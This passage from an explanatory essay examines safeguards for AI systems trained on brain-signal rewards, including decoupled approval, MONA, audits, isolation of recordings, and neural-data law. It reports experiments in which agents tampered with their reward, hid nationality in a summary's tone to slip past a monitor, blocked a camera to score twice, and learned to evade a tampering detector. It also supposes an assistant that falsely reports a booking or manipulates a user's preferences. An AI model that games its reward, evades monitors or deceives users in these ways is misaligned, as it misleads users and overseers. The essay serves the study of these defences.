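| Honest work | 1 | 0 |
| Tampering | 6 | 5 |
| Average | 3.5 | 2.5 |

Tampering raises both averages by the same amount, so honest work keeps its lead of exactly 1 point. The general proof is short. With a policy gradient, the update is

Δθ = η × (δ + c) × ∇ log π(k)

where k is the proposed action, δ is the person's true approval of it, and c is the corruption. Because the agent draws k independently of the action it carries out, c is unrelated to k. The average of ∇ log π(k) over the policy's own choices is zero, since making one action more likely makes the others less likely. The corruption therefore has no effect on the average update, though it does add noise.

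Uesato and colleagues tested this in a simulated 3D world where an agent collected apples. The computer stored the feedback as the distance between two blocks, which the agent could push or throw.

| Training method | Episodes with tampering | Average true reward |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 78% | 1.0 |
| Approval of the action taken | 18% | 13.4 |
| Decoupled approval | 6% | 13.7 |
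| Rewards the agent could not alter | 6% | 14.8 |

The approval figures are for policy gradients. With another learning method, Q-learning, decoupling reduced tampering from 26 to 12 per cent. Much of the improvement with policy gradients came from using approval and planning only one step ahead, which alone reduced tampering from 78 to 18 per cent. The approval came from a network that had already learned the task from true rewards, so the test did not depend on people's judgement. Training took about 100 million steps.

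The corruption cancels only if it changes every score equally. Pleasant music that puts the woman in a good mood raises her response to any proposal, so the assistant gains nothing by playing it. But a sales pitch for dawn flights may raise her response only to dawn flights. If the 5 points in the example went only to the tampering action, that action would average 2.5 against 1 for honest work, and training would favour it. Uesato and colleagues call such actions "self-aggrandizing" and acknowledge that their assumption is too strong for many real settings.

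Brain signals raise a further difficulty, because the person has to react to something that has not happened. If the arm moves left, a viewer judging whether it should have moved right has to read a description or imagine the movement, and the response loses the immediacy that makes ErrPs attractive. Uesato and colleagues note that people may find it harder to judge actions the agent did not take, since they must work out what would have followed. A simulated clip of the other movement might restore some of the immediacy. But the viewer would also be reacting to the real arm, and engineers would have to separate the two responses, which would be especially hard with fNIRS because its signal lags by several seconds.

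Showing someone a second chatbot answer is easier, because an answer looks the same whether or not anybody acts on it. But the person may not know whether the answer is true. To disapprove of a false report for the right reason, the woman would have to read a description such as "Tell the customer that the flight is booked, although the booking failed," and somebody other than the assistant would have to check that the description was accurate. Once she understood it, she could say no, which would be a clearer signal than her EEG.

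### Short horizons with approval

Farquhar and colleagues also use approval but leave out the decoupling. Their method, Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval, trains each step only on its own reward, so the agent gets no credit for rewards that arrive later. An overseer adds a score for how useful the step is likely to be in future, to keep the agent from becoming short-sighted. The agent learns plans that look good to the overseer in advance, but not plans that pay off later in ways the overseer did not foresee.

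In the example of Bob and the conspiracy theories, training would count the first step as −100 and ignore the later rewards, so the agent would have no reason to convert him.

The three experiments in *MONA* covered different kinds of reward hacking:

- **Programming.** A language model wrote tests for a program and then the program itself. With ordinary training, it learned to write correct but very simple tests, which bad programs could pass. With MONA, its measured reward was lower but its programs did better on tests the researchers had kept back.
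- **Loans.** A model summarised loan applications and then decided on them from the summaries, while a monitor penalised any mention of nationality. The researchers had built the data so that nationality always predicted the right answer. With ordinary training, the model learned to hide nationality in the tone of the summary. With MONA, it scored about as well as it could without using nationality.
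- **A blocked camera.** In a grid game, an agent was supposed to push one block into a hole. With a long enough horizon, it learned to put a block in front of the camera that would have ended the game, and then scored twice. With MONA, it did not.

Of the MONA test cases, blocking the camera is the closest to interfering with a headset. If an arm had to make several moves before the electrodes slipped, MONA would remove the incentive to begin. But it does not help when one step is enough, such as sending a false report of a booking or a picture that excites the visual cortex. Farquhar and colleagues say the method cannot fix such cases, and give flattery as an example. MONA also removes only the incentive that comes from training, so a model that had already learned elsewhere to manipulate people might still do so.

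An agent trained with MONA cannot learn good strategies that its overseer fails to recognise. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of a famous move by the Go program AlphaGo that experts first took for a blunder. Because of this limitation, they did not recommend MONA for the systems of early 2025.

With neural feedback, approval would have to come from deliberate judgement, with the brain signal as a supplement at most. The overseer has to estimate how useful an action will be later, and an ErrP indicates only that something looked wrong. A robotic arm trained step by step on ErrPs alone would avoid any move that looked odd at the time, even if the task required it.

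Judging actions by their results would bring the original problem back. Farquhar and colleagues tried this in the loan task. A fixed model made a decision from each summary, and that decision served as the approval. The summarising model again learned to pass on nationality through its tone. This is awkward for brain-based rewards, because delayed judgements are the best remedy for false beliefs. If the woman rates the assistant a week later, she knows whether she had a ticket, but the assistant may have changed what she likes in the meantime. Training on her later verdict would reward the assistant for changing her tastes as well as for getting the ticket. Developers can avoid this by using delayed verdicts to check the system and not to train it.

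### Weaker uses of the signal

All the safeguards so far assume that the system is trained to maximize the brain signal. If it isn't, training puts much less pressure on it to find weaknesses in the decoder. The signal is still just as noisy, but its errors stay roughly the same because training doesn't push the system towards them.

One such use is Donoso's proposal to weight ratings by decoded confidence. Suppose a rating is +1 or −1, and engineers multiply it by a weight between 0.5 and 1.5. A system that learned to trigger the confidence signal could at most triple the effect of a rating. It could not turn a rejection into an approval, and triggering confidence during a rejection would increase its penalty. It would still gain by making people confident of something false, so the weighting limits manipulation but does not remove the incentive for it.

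If brain signals only flag answers for review, a reviewer sets the reward, so the system earns nothing for causing a particular brain response. It might still learn to avoid flags if reviews tend to lower its reward. Reviewers can counter this by checking a random sample of unflagged answers. If they check 5 per cent, a problem that affects 100 of those answers has a 99 per cent chance of appearing in the sample at least once.

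An ErrP could also stop an action. It arrives soon enough to halt a robot arm but too late to recall an email. Zhang and colleagues use a similar gate in their image system. Its models never change, so they cannot learn from one user how to fool the next user's decoder. The drawback is false alarms, which can outnumber correct ones when errors are rare. Engineers would also have to avoid later training the system only on episodes that no ErrP had stopped, because this would turn the gate back into a reward.

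The most cautious use of brain signals is to audit a model trained without them. Developers record people's brain responses to the model's answers and look for problems the ratings missed. Because the model wasn't trained on these signals, it hasn't adapted to the audit's weaknesses.

An agent can learn to evade an audit if the audit becomes part of training. Uesato and colleagues trained a network to detect tampering, and it caught every episode in which a held-out agent tampered. They then trained a new agent with a penalty for suspected tampering, and ended the episode if the detector put the probability of tampering above 50 per cent. The new agent tampered in 84 per cent of episodes, and in 46 per cent of all episodes it did so without triggering the cut-off. It had learned to move the two blocks alternately, a little at a time. Farquhar and colleagues compare training against a weak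 monitor to breeding bacteria that resist an antibiotic.

Developers can make an audit unreliable without training on it, by discarding every model that fails and trying again. If each bad model has a 10 per cent chance of passing, the chance that at least one of 20 passes is 1 − 0.9²⁰, or 88 per cent. A final audit with new people and a different decoder would still catch 90 per cent of the bad models that passed the first, if the two audits' errors were independent. It would stay that reliable only if developers used it once. Uesato and colleagues mention using a tampering detector only to decide whether to release a system, but a failed test has to lead to a real investigation, or developers will again be selecting models that happen to pass.

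### Access to recordings and informed checks

A travel assistant does not need EEG data to book a flight, so engineers can run the decoder on a separate computer that the assistant cannot change, and return only a score, rounded and averaged over several answers. This makes it harder for the assistant to learn which claims a particular person accepts without question, or which pictures excite her, but the coarser score also slows learning of the intended task. Everitt and colleagues do not expect isolation or encryption to work indefinitely, because a capable enough agent may find a way around most defences.

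Developers also need to check whether a rising score still reflects better work. They could take a random sample of answers throughout training, tell people what actually happened, and ask some days later whether they approve. If the decoded score rises while this informed approval falls, training should stop. The study need not be large. With 200 cases early in training and 200 later, a fall in approval from 90 to 80 per cent would be nearly three standard errors. Some of the judges should be people who have never used the system, because using it may have changed the other judges' standards.

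### Consent and the law

People who agree to wear a headset cannot know everything the recording may reveal. Donoso points out that future discoveries may allow researchers to extract new signals from existing recordings. He counts this as an advantage, but someone who consented to a satisfaction score may turn out to have disclosed much more. Deleting the raw recordings would protect participants, though engineers could then no longer recheck the decoder. Zhang and colleagues call for informed consent, encryption, and safeguards against decoding private mental states without permission.

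UNESCO's member states adopted a non-binding *Recommendation on the Ethics of Neurotechnology* in November 2025. It asks governments to treat neural data as sensitive and require informed consent, and it warns against using neurotechnology to monitor workers' productivity. Paid raters who wear EEG headsets would be an obvious case to examine under these guidelines.

In the United States, Colorado and California added neural data to their privacy laws in 2024. Montana and Connecticut followed in 2025, and Connecticut's change took effect in July 2026. Colorado, Montana and Connecticut generally require consent, while California gives people a right to limit how companies use the data. Colorado's law applies only if a company uses the data to identify someone or intends to, and the Colorado and Connecticut laws exclude people acting as employees, so some paid raters may have no protection under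 them. All four laws govern what companies do with a recording, but they barely address what an AI system may learn to do to the person wearing the headset.

### Safeguards and routes compared

No published study appears to have tested these safeguards against an AI system trying to raise a brain-based reward. The entries below are therefore based on how each safeguard works and on experiments with other rewards. It is hardest to stop a system from raising the reward by giving people false beliefs, because almost every safeguard that helps involves telling people the truth before they judge.

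| Safeguard | Errors the decoder misses | Stimuli that excite the brain | False beliefs | Lasting changes in the person | Interference with equipment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed recordings and decoder | No | Partly | No | Yes, during training | Yes, during training |
| KL penalty | Partly | Mostly, if unusual | Very little | Partly | Partly |
| Lowest score of several decoders | Mostly, if independent | Partly | No | No | Partly |
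| Retraining on top-scoring outputs | Partly | Partly | Only with informed labels | No | No |
| Current reward function | No | No | No | Partly | Decoder settings only |
| Decoupled approval | No | Partly | Only with true descriptions | If all scores shift equally | If all scores shift equally |
| MONA | No | No | No | If they take several steps | If it takes several steps |
| Signal used only for audits | Partly | Mostly | No | Partly | Mostly |
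| Recordings kept from the system | No | Partly | Partly | Partly | Mostly |
| Delayed, informed checks | Detect them | Detect them | Detect them | Only with new judges | Detect it |
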